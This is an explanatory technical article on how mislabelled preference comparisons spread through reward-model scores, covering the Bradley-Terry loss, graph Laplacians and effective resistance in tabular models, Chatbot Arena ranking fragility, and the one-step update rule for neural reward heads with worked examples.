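# How comparison errors spread through a reward model's shared features

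## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. People should like responses with higher scores more. Companies use these scores to train chatbots because people could not grade every answer a chatbot produces during training.

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons in which people, and increasingly language models, choose between two responses to the same prompt. Some of these choices are wrong. Because one network scores all responses, a wrong choice can also change the scores of responses that were not in any comparison.

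### What the scores are for

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure, RLHF, in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers. They then use its scores to adjust a language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

A simple program can grade some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that such rules often cannot capture more complex preferences. A unit test cannot check whether a story has a good plot. A language model could write out a reasoned verdict instead, but each judgement would take hundreds of tokens (words or word fragments). According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *HelpSteer3-Preference*,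 a reward model needs about as much computation as generating one token. This is a large part of its appeal when training requires a very large number of scores.

Developers also use reward models without any further training. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both training and selection can lead to reward over-optimisation, in which pushing scores higher makes the responses worse by the standard that the scores were supposed to track. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how, with best-of-n selection, quality first rises and then falls as n grows. Choosing the highest score favours good responses, but it also favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake, so it matters a good deal where the mistakes are.

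### From choices to scores

From here on, a "comparison" means one training record, consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred response. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected 40,476 comparisons, using responses written by seventeen language models. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marked that neither response was valid. The team discarded any pair that even one person marked this way. For each remaining pair, it kept the three closest judgements and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two steps on the scale. Otherwise it averaged them, so the label a reward model learns from can differ from any one person's judgement. The team included pairs that averaged to a tie in the published data but did not train the reward model on them.

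Other datasets are far larger and rely on machines. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators checked a small part under a strict protocol, and language models guided by the human labels checked much of the rest.

To get from labels to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

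P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe one set of assumptions under which the rule holds. Every response has a true value, each annotator sees that value distorted by a personal bias, and the difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which gives similar curves.

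Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels likely. For one comparison in which y⁺ won and y⁻ lost, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training minimises its average over all comparisons. Call the gap between the two scores d. The derivative of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so each comparison pushes the winner up and the loser down with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. Suppose the model puts one response 2 points above another. A label that agrees pushes with a force of 0.12. A label that disagrees pushes with 0.88, about seven times as hard. A wrong label on an easy pair is therefore a strong training signal, and nothing in the loss marks it as suspicious.

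Only differences enter the formula. Add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x and it cancels:

(r(x, y⁺) + c(x)) − (r(x, y⁻) + c(x)) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 103 and 101. If annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the added constant can differ for each prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which also compares responses to one prompt. But saying that an error raised a response's score by 0.3 is meaningful only relative to another specified response.

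Real choices need not follow the Bradley-Terry rule. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the training loss in such cases gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness here is Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard distance-like measure between probability distributions), averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. When the rule does hold, a perfect fit on unlimited data recovers the true probabilities for the pairs that appear, but the theorem does not cover other pairs.

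### A score for each response, or shared features

The formula does not specify the form of r. The older design, the tabular model, fits a separate score for every response. It works well when there are few items to score and many comparisons of each. Sun and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. The items scored there are the language models themselves, and the only aim is to rank them.

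In reward modelling, each response corresponds to a player, but annotators usually compare it only once. N responses therefore come with N/2 comparisons, while reliably estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Suppose a tabular model, which fits a separate score to each response, is trained on a pair that appears once and shares no response with any other pair. The loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the winner's lead d grows, so the best fit is an infinite gap, and the model memorises the label without learning anything else.

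A tabular model learns nothing about a response that appears in no training comparison. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this fact in a proof. If the true values of responses are independent of one another, the best estimate for a response outside the compared set remains the overall average, regardless of the labels.

A neural reward model gets round this by computing

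r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The score of a response y to a prompt x is w · h(x, y). The feature vector h(x, y) is the list of numbers, typically several thousand, by which the network represents the prompt and response. The reward head w is a list of weights of the same length, and the score is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design as a dedicated linear head on top of a language model's internal representations. Wang and colleagues built their reward model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the representation at the token that ends the response. Training usually adjusts both w and the network that produces h, but the main point can be seen in the simpler case where h is fixed. The difference between the scores of two responses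 is then w · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)), so a comparison carries information about the weights of the features in which the two responses differ, and the model uses those same weights to score every other response.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small reward model whose features are easy to interpret. The model predicts whether a user will prefer an answer that draws on stored personal information over one that does not. In one experiment, it used just twelve features, such as the number of headings and a rating of how relevant the memories were. Using 291 clear comparisons, and always tested on people left out of the fitting, it predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. Anything the model learned about headings from one person's choice, even a mistaken one, applied to every answer with headings.

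A reward model has to share features across responses, because nearly every response it scores in use is absent from its training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts with 600 responses each, with each response used in only one pair. They then tested best-of-n selection on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each, which meant scoring more than a million unseen responses. Reinforcement learning also produces unseen responses, since the language model keeps writing new text as it changes.

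### What counts as a wrong label

A comparison error is a label that contradicts the preference the reward model is meant to learn. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) gives a clear example from a widely used Anthropic dataset. A user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for suggestions for other activities. The response labelled as better carries on about board games, while the rejected one suggests activities like dancing, hiking and cooking together.

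Comparison errors can be random or systematic. A random flip is equally likely whatever the two responses are like, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which each label in a clean dataset is reversed with the same probability ε. A systematic error is more likely when the responses differ in some feature. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical cases in which longer answers look more helpful than they are, or annotators choose a fluent wrong answer over a correct one. Systematic errors push in the same direction, so they affect what a reward model learns differently from random flips.

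Near-ties produce labels that look like comparison errors but are not. If the true scores of two responses differ by only 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 47.5% of labels will favour the slightly worse one. Aouad and colleagues drew labels from this model without any annotators, using the scores of a large reward model as the truth, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the lower-scoring response.

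The other is honest disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found that annotators disagreed over which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. More than three quarters of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Mistakes and garbled output in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Two people can disagree because one likes short answers and the other likes long ones, without either making a mistake. But a reward model gives each response a single score, and the models tested in the paper favoured one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

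Annotators may sometimes have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), based on decades of survey research, that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever catches their attention. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that the inconsistencies were biased in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, which would be surprising if their inconsistency were only random flips.

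### How often labels go wrong

Disagreement is easy to measure and common even when taste should play no part. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that many labels record near-ties. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators judging long research reports agreed on 63% of items at first and about 85% after discussion. Discussion is unlikely to resolve real differences in taste, so some of the early disagreement was probably oversight, though people also give way to each other.

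Published agreement figures can look much better than this, often because the data were filtered. *HelpSteer2* (2024) raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 by keeping only the three closest judgements per item. These figures are Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 after a similar procedure, but they also recruited more selectively, so not all of the gain comes from filtering. Still, a dataset without its disputed items will show high agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right.

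Measuring actual comparison errors is harder, because someone has to decide which label was right. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their own lab relabel 160 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. In 25% of cases the majority preferred the response that the original label had rejected. In another 25% the majority judged both responses bad, so the original label for those pairs is close to arbitrary. With 160 pairs, each figure has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and some of the reversals will be differences of taste rather than errors.

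Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) covered far more data in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* by using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives a low probability. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of the Anthropic dataset and 48% of SHP, a collection drawn from online forums. The SHP figure is doubtful, because a dataset with 48% of its labels wrong would carry almost no information. More likely, the classifier was poor at predicting forum users' preferences, and Cleanlab counted near-ties and disagreements as errors. Its figure for the Anthropic data is also well above the one from human relabelling.

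The error rate seems to be a few percent for carefully filtered data and up to a quarter for older crowdworker data, with wide margins of error on both estimates. Even at 1%, a training set of 26 million comparisons contains 260,000 errors.

A mislabelled comparison affects the two designs differently. In a tabular model, it can change the scores of only those responses that a chain of comparisons links to the mislabelled pair, and the size of the change depends on a matrix called the graph Laplacian. In a neural reward model, it changes the weights w, which can change the score of any response, including ones not yet written. After one wrong label, which other scores change, by how much, and in which direction?

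## How an error spreads when every response has its own score

In a tabular model, only comparisons link one response's score to another's, so the effect of a single wrong label is simple enough to work out by hand. Statisticians have used this model to rank players and teams since Zermelo introduced it in 1929 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Most of the statistical theory concerns chance variation in the results rather than wrong labels, but the same matrix determines how both affect the scores.

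### From a flipped label to new scores

The comparison graph has a point for each response and an edge between any two responses that someone compared. The score of response i is uᵢ, and the number of comparisons between i and j is mᵢⱼ. Training settles when, for every response, the total upward push on its score from wins equals the total downward push from losses.

Flipping one label turns a comparison that i won into one that j won. The old label pushed i up and j down with force 1 − σ(d), where d = uᵢ − uⱼ is the gap between their scores. The new label pushes i down and j up with force σ(d). The force on each score therefore changes by (1 − σ(d)) + σ(d) = 1, whatever the gap. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also treat a flip as removing one vote and adding its reverse.

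The scores then move until the pushes balance again, and how far they move depends on how firmly the other comparisons hold them. When the gap between two responses changes slightly, each comparison between them pushes back in proportion to the slope of the logistic function, σ′(d) = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)). This slope is 0.25 for equal scores and about 0.10 for a gap of 2. The edge between i and j therefore has the weight

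wᵢⱼ = mᵢⱼ σ′(uᵢ − uⱼ).

The graph Laplacian L is the matrix that collects these weights. Its diagonal entry for response i is the sum of the weights on i's edges, and its entry for the pair i, j is −wᵢⱼ. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, obtains the same matrix as the second derivative of the training loss. Multiplying L by a list of score changes δ gives the outside push that would hold the scores in their new positions. The flip supplies a push of −1 on i and +1 on j, so Lδ = −(eᵢ − eⱼ), where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Solving for δ gives

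δ ≈ −L⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ).

L has no ordinary inverse because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The pseudo-inverse L⁺ gives the solution whose score changes add up to zero. The formula is approximate because the weights shift a little as the scores change.

### Score changes as voltages

Both Chen and Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, read this equation as a description of an electrical circuit. Each edge is a wire with conductance wᵢⱼ, and so with resistance 1/wᵢⱼ. Feed one unit of current into the circuit at j and draw it out at i. The voltages at the points are then the score changes δ. The voltage difference between i and j is their effective resistance,

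Rᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ L⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ),

which is the resistance of a single wire that could replace the whole circuit between those two points. Flipping one label between i and j moves their gap by Rᵢⱼ.

In an example with four responses, A, B, C and D, the comparisons form the path A–B–C–D, with ten on each edge, and the scores are nearly equal. Each edge weighs 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so its resistance is 1/2.5 = 0.4. If one label between B and C flips from B to C, the current enters at C and leaves at B. The edge between them is its only route, so the gap moves by 0.4 in C's favour. No current flows between A and B or between C and D, so those gaps stay the same. A therefore falls with B and D rises with C, which moves the gap between A and D by 0.4 as well, even though nobody compared them.

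Adding ten comparisons between A and D turns the path into a ring. The current now has a second route from C to B, through D and A, with a resistance of 1.2. This route is in parallel with the direct edge, so the effective resistance between B and C is 0.3. Three quarters of the current takes the direct edge, and the rest takes the second route, which changes each of the other three gaps by 0.1. Adding ten comparisons each for A–C and B–D would complete the graph.

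| Gap | Change on the path | Change on the ring | Change with all six pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A–B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C–D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A–C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B–D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A–D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

More comparisons give the error more routes, so the A–B and C–D gaps, which didn't change on the path, now change a little, but the large changes shrink. With all six pairs compared, A and D are at the same voltage, so the gap between them doesn't change. In general, if every pair among n responses is compared with the same weight w, a flip changes its own pair's gap by 2/(nw) and doesn't affect the gap between any two responses outside that pair.

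Refitting the scores exactly shows how accurate the approximation is. If B and C had won five comparisons each on the path, flipping one result makes the record 4–6, and the fitted gap becomes ln(6/4) = 0.405. On the ring, the exact figure is 0.302. The formula is less accurate for lopsided pairs. If B had won nine of its ten comparisons with C on the path, flipping one of those wins would shrink the gap from ln 9 = 2.20 to ln 4 = 1.39. That is a change of 0.81, while the formula predicts 1.11. The true change is still twice as large as for an evenly matched pair, because the logistic curve is flatter there and the remaining comparisons constrain the gap less.

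The circuit also gives a limit on how far the error can move any gap. Han and colleagues use the maximum principle, a standard fact about circuits: no two points can differ in voltage by more than the points where the current enters and leaves. So, within the approximation, no gap moves by more than the mislabelled pair's own gap. That gap moves by at most 1/wᵢⱼ, because adding wires to a circuit never raises an effective resistance.

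### Bottlenecks

The Fiedler value, λ₂, measures how well connected a comparison graph is. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L (the smallest is always zero, because of the free constant). Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, explain that λ₂ is positive exactly when the graph is connected, and small when only a few edges join dense parts of the graph. In the example, λ₂ is 1.46 for the path, 5 for the ring and 10 for the complete graph.

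The largest effective resistance in a graph of n responses lies between 1/(nλ₂) and 2/λ₂. A large Fiedler value, λ₂, therefore guarantees that no single flip changes any gap by much. On the ring, the upper limit is 2/5 = 0.4, which equals the resistance between opposite corners.

A small Fiedler value is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show which labels are dangerous. Suppose two large groups of responses have plenty of comparisons inside each group but only a single edge of ten comparisons between them. Flipping one label on that edge shifts every score in one group by 0.4 relative to every score in the other, while a flip inside either group changes almost nothing. Effective resistance distinguishes the two cases because it is defined for a particular pair of responses, whereas λ₂ is a single value for the whole graph.

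### What the error bounds cover

Statisticians mostly assume that every label follows the Bradley-Terry rule, and study how far the fitted scores land from the true ones by chance. Han and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the errors in the fitted scores are L⁺ applied to the noise on the edges, which is the difference between the recorded wins and the wins expected under the true scores. Each surprising result acts as a current, as a flipped label does. Together, these currents give the fitted gap between i and j a variance of Rᵢⱼ.

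This lets us compare the effect of one flip with the noise already present. On the path, the B–C gap has a standard deviation of √0.4 = 0.63, so a flip that moves it by 0.4 is well within ordinary chance variation. With far more data and an effective resistance of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 and a flip moves the gap by only 0.01. A single error therefore matters less as data grows, even relative to the noise. Systematic errors can still matter because their currents run in the same direction and add up, and the bounds below don't cover them.

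Fang and colleagues trace the earliest results from a 1999 proof for complete graphs to later work on random graphs in which every pair has the same chance of a comparison. Real comparison graphs are much less even. For general graphs, researchers first used the Fiedler value, λ₂, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that if λ₂ is large enough, the graph achieves the smallest possible worst-case error. Li and colleagues then bounded the error of the worst-estimated score, assuming only a connected graph and enough comparisons on each edge. Their bound is inversely proportional to λ₂ and grows with the ratio between the most and the fewest opponents that any item has.

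Bounds of this kind are valid but can be extremely loose. In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved that with many comparisons per edge, the relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. For n items in a line, their bound grows as √n, while an earlier bound based on the spectral gap (an eigenvalue measure closely related to λ₂) grew as n². For a hundred items, that is 10 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The difference is even larger for a barbell, two dense clusters joined by a long chain, where their bound grows as √n and the earlier one as n^3.5.

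Chen extends the resistance result to the usual maximum-likelihood scores, for each pair of items, and argues that spectral-gap bounds do not give the correct error rates. Distance in the graph can matter little. If n items are in a row and each is compared only with items up to r places away, once r reaches about √n, estimating the score difference between two distant items is nearly as easy as between neighbours. The many parallel routes along the row keep its total resistance low.

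Chen's theorem came with conditions that are difficult to check on a given graph. In October 2026 Han and colleagues removed them. They prove that, with high probability and for all pairs at once, the error in the fitted gap between i and j is at most a constant times

√(Rᵢⱼ log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

provided that the true scores stay within a fixed range and λ₂ grows faster than (log n)². The resistance term reflects how well the data pin down that particular pair. The Fiedler term reflects weak spots anywhere in the graph, and one might suspect it of being an artefact of the proof. Han and colleagues rule this out with an example. Two items are each compared k times with every one of n − 2 others, and never with each other. As n grows, the resistance between the two goes to zero. Yet for one choice of true scores, the fitted gap keeps a bias of about 3/(4k) however large n becomes. Each of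 the other items has only 2k comparisons, so its own score remains uncertain, and because the logistic function is curved these uncertainties don't average out.

### A few votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a large-scale example of the tabular model. Users see answers from two language models to the same prompt and vote for one. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's effect with a first-order approximation, removed the votes with the largest estimated effects, and refitted the scores exactly to confirm the result. Removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

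GPT-4-1106-preview lost both votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b in 43rd place and Stripedhyena-nous-7b in 45th. When the team asked GPT-5.1 to judge the answers, it rated both votes as atypical. They may well be comparison errors, though votes that reflected unusual taste would look the same. The overtaken model took part in neither vote.

It makes sense that the search found upsets, because removing a vote takes away only that vote's push, which is 0.5 for an evenly matched pair but close to 1 when a strong model loses to a weak one. Flipping a vote always changes the push by 1. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared flipping and removing votes on seven datasets. In three of them, including MT-Bench, a small benchmark with expert judges, they needed exactly half as many flips as removals to change the leader, which is the ratio evenly matched pairs would produce. On the Chatbot Arena data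 they needed three flips or five removals, whereas Huang and colleagues needed only two removals. Both searches are approximate, so an even smaller set could exist.

A single vote has little effect on the scores. Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected graph where no pair meets more than once, the effective resistance between two items depends mainly on how many comparisons each item has. The 57,477 votes cover 64 models, and each vote involves two of them, so a model has about 1,800 votes on average. If the same approximation holds here, flipping one vote between two evenly matched models moves their gap by about 4 × (1/1,800 + 1/1,800) = 0.004, which changes the predicted chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point. Two votes could change the leader because the top two models were almost tied, and Huang and colleagues find that rankings tend to be more fragile when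 scores are close.

Altered votes also change the ranking much more when they are chosen deliberately. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. Random errors must be far more numerous to have a visible effect. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing 10% of votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places. Swapping two models is also harder if their confidence intervals must not overlap. One well-chosen flip swapped the models on either side of 22nd place, but it took twelve to establish the new order with non-overlapping confidence intervals.

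MT-Bench was much more robust, and changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully designed questions explain this. MT-Bench also ranks only six models, and wider gaps between them could also make the ranking more robust.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a vote between two models can change the rank of a third, because one fit produces all the scores together. This can happen in two ways. One of the two models in the vote can move past the third, even in a perfectly balanced graph. Or the third can move relative to other models outside the vote, as A and D did on the ring, which requires some imbalance in how often different pairs are compared.

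### Where the spread stops

If a comparison graph has separate components, with no chain of comparisons linking them, flipping the result of a comparison in one component doesn't change the score gaps within the others. However, Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can then rank two items from different components.

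A response that nobody compared is a component by itself, so the data don't determine its score. Li and colleagues fit their scores with a small penalty on large values, as is common, and this penalty makes an uncompared response's score exactly zero whatever the labels are.

Reward-model data consist almost entirely of such fragments. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links one prompt to another, and in a tabular model an error on one prompt can't affect scores on another. Most datasets are divided much further. The 300,000 separate pairs in the experiment described earlier form 300,000 fragments of two responses each. Sun and colleagues argue for also comparing responses to different prompts because this can help a model that learns from features. In a tabular model, these comparisons would join fragments and let both information and errors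 spread between them.

In an isolated pair, no other comparison counteracts a wrong label, and the fitted gap is infinite. Finite scores exist only if, however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. A penalty makes the gap finite even where that condition fails, but it doesn't correct a wrong label. With a penalty of 0.05(uᵢ² + uⱼ²), for instance, the fitted gap is 2.13 in favour of whichever response the label names. Flipping the label changes the gap by 4.26, more than ten times the shift on the path, and leaves every other score unchanged.

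On typical reward-model data, then, the tabular model confines each error to one pair and gets that pair completely wrong. Sports statisticians faced a similar difficulty with teams that had not yet played. One solution, which Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Springall, is to compute each competitor's score as a weighted sum of measured features, with the same weights for everyone.

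## How one mislabelled comparison moves the scores of other responses

A neural reward model is trained in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels for some comparisons more likely. If only the reward head w changes and the feature vectors stay fixed, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out how one label affects every other score.

### The one-step rule

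Take a comparison whose label names y⁺ as the better response and y⁻ as the worse one, and write h⁺ and h⁻ for their feature vectors. If the label is wrong, y⁺ is really the worse of the two. The loss is −log σ(w · h⁺ − w · h⁻). Its gradient with respect to w is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where

g = σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺))

is the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate η sets:

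new w = w + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻).

Any response z, to any prompt, has the score w · h_z. Its score therefore changes by

Δr(z) = η · g · ⟨h_z, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, as does the dot in w · h_z. Razin and colleagues derive this rule for standard reward models. The rule is exact for a step of any size because the score is linear in w.

The factors η and g are the same for every response, so the inner product determines which scores move and in which direction. The score of z rises if its features have a larger inner product with the labelled winner's features than with the loser's. The prompt matters only through the features, so an error on a cooking question can change the score of an answer about tax law.

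Since only differences between scores mean anything, the more useful form of the rule is for a pair. The gap between two responses z₁ and z₂ changes by

ηg⟨h_z₁ − h_z₂, h⁺ − h⁻⟩.

Whatever z₁ and z₂ have in common cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A mislabelled comparison therefore changes the difference between their scores only if they differ in the same features as the mislabelled pair, or in features that overlap with those.

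### The tabular model as a special case

Suppose each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The weight on that feature is then the response's score, which can change independently of the others, so this "one-hot" model is the tabular model. The difference h⁺ − h⁻ has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) writes a game result the same way when it treats chess-style Elo ratings as a regression. The inner product of this difference with a response's feature vector is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other response, so the update raises the winner's score by ηg, lowers the loser's by ηg and leaves all other scores unchanged.

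This is the Elo update. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) note in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* that Elo amounts to gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, one game at a time with a fixed step size.

In a tabular model, an error spreads from one response to another only through later comparisons. If a wrong label has pushed C's score too high, D gains more from beating C and loses less when C wins, so D's score drifts upwards too. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti bound the speed of this spread using the Fiedler value of a Laplacian built from how often each pair is compared. With shared features, the update on a mislabelled pair can change other responses' scores in the same step.

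### Why a wrong label gives the larger step

When the model already has the better response 2 points ahead, a wrong label pushes about seven times as hard as a right one. At a lead of d, the ratio between the two values of g is

σ(d) / σ(−d) = e^d.

When the model scores the better response above the worse one by d = 3, a wrong label produces a training step about 20 times as large as a correct label does. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, d is negative and the correct label produces the larger step, which helps correct the model's mistake. As the model improves, each labelling error therefore does relatively more damage.

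Most attempts to change this come from work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, with the same loss and therefore the same factor g. According to *ROPO* (2024), this weighting can amplify noise, and the paper replaces it with a more conservative weight where the model strongly disagrees with the label. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) changes the loss so that the influence of a mislabelled pair fades away, unlike in standard DPO. But both changes also weaken the effect of correct labels on pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

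*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead corrects for the rate of flipped labels on average. When a pair's label is flipped, it takes a larger step in the wrong direction than standard DPO does. The correction helps overall only because fewer than half the labels are flipped.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 for how far to trust its label. A comparison with a weight of one half has no effect. The paper also notes that reversing every label and replacing every weight with one minus itself leaves the likelihood unchanged. A model that treats every label as correct can therefore fit as well as one that treats every label as reversed, so choosing between them requires something other than the fit.

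### A worked example

Let each response have two features, accuracy and length, and let the reward head be w = (1, 0), so the score depends only on accuracy. An annotator compares a short accurate response, (1, 0), with a long inaccurate one, (0, 2). Their scores are 1 and 0, so the model ranks them correctly, but the annotator picks the long one by mistake.

The labelled winner is now (0, 2), and h⁺ − h⁻ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The model gave the opposite outcome a probability of g = σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. With the right label, g would have been σ(0 − 1) = 0.27. At a learning rate of 0.1, the wrong label changes the head to

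(1, 0) + 0.1 × 0.73 × (−1, 2) = (0.93, 0.15).

The model's score now increases with length. Two responses to a different prompt, (1, 3) and (1, 0), are equally accurate but differ in length, and they were tied before the step. Their difference is (0, 3), and its inner product with (−1, 2) is 6, so the longer one now scores higher by 0.1 × 0.73 × 6 = 0.44.

| | Before | After the wrong label | After the right label |
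|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 1 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Weight on length | 0 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Lead of (1, 0) over (0, 2), the compared pair | 1 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Lead of (1, 3) over (1, 0), the unseen pair | 0 | 0.44 | −0.16 |

The unseen pair moved by 0.44, more than the mislabelled pair, which moved by 0.37. Here a pair with a bigger difference in length can move further than the pair the annotator saw, whereas in a tabular model an error has its largest effect on the mislabelled pair.

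Even the correct label gives length a slightly negative weight, because the accurate response happened to be the shorter one and a single comparison can't show which difference mattered. For the same reason, a wrong label changes the weight on length even if the annotator simply clicked the wrong button. If the inaccurate response had been just as short, (0, 0), the error would have lowered the weight on accuracy without breaking the tie between the unseen responses.

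For some pairs of responses, the mislabelled comparison doesn't change the score gap. If one response beats another by two units of accuracy and one of length, the inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, because the decrease from accuracy offsets the increase from length.

If the next comparisons repeat the same pair with the correct label, it takes three of them to bring the weight on length below zero. The first lowers it from 0.146 to 0.077, and the second to 0.015. Real training data seldom contain the same pair again, so correcting the weight depends on other comparisons whose responses differ in length, and in a fully trained model the number of these comparisons matters a great deal.

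### The distance between the two feature vectors

The step in the weights has length ηg‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, where ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ is the distance between the two feature vectors, √5 or about 2.24 in the example. If the long response had been (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), with g unchanged, the distance would have been 1.41 and the unseen pair would have shifted by 0.22 instead of 0.44. The change in the mislabelled pair's own gap is proportional to the square of the distance, so it would have been 0.15 instead of 0.37.

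Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied this factor, the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, in real reward models. The formula is exact at the reward head. For the network underneath, they proved only that the gradient's size has an upper limit proportional to the distance, assuming the network responds smoothly to changes in its weights. When they measured gradients for the whole network, the gradient rose steadily with the distance among pairs with nearly the same gap in scores, and so nearly the same g.

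The distance varies a lot between kinds of task. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the responses in safety and chat pairs are far apart. For example, one may refuse a harmful request while the other complies. Reasoning pairs, which may differ only in one faulty line of code, have the smallest distances and produce the weakest gradients.

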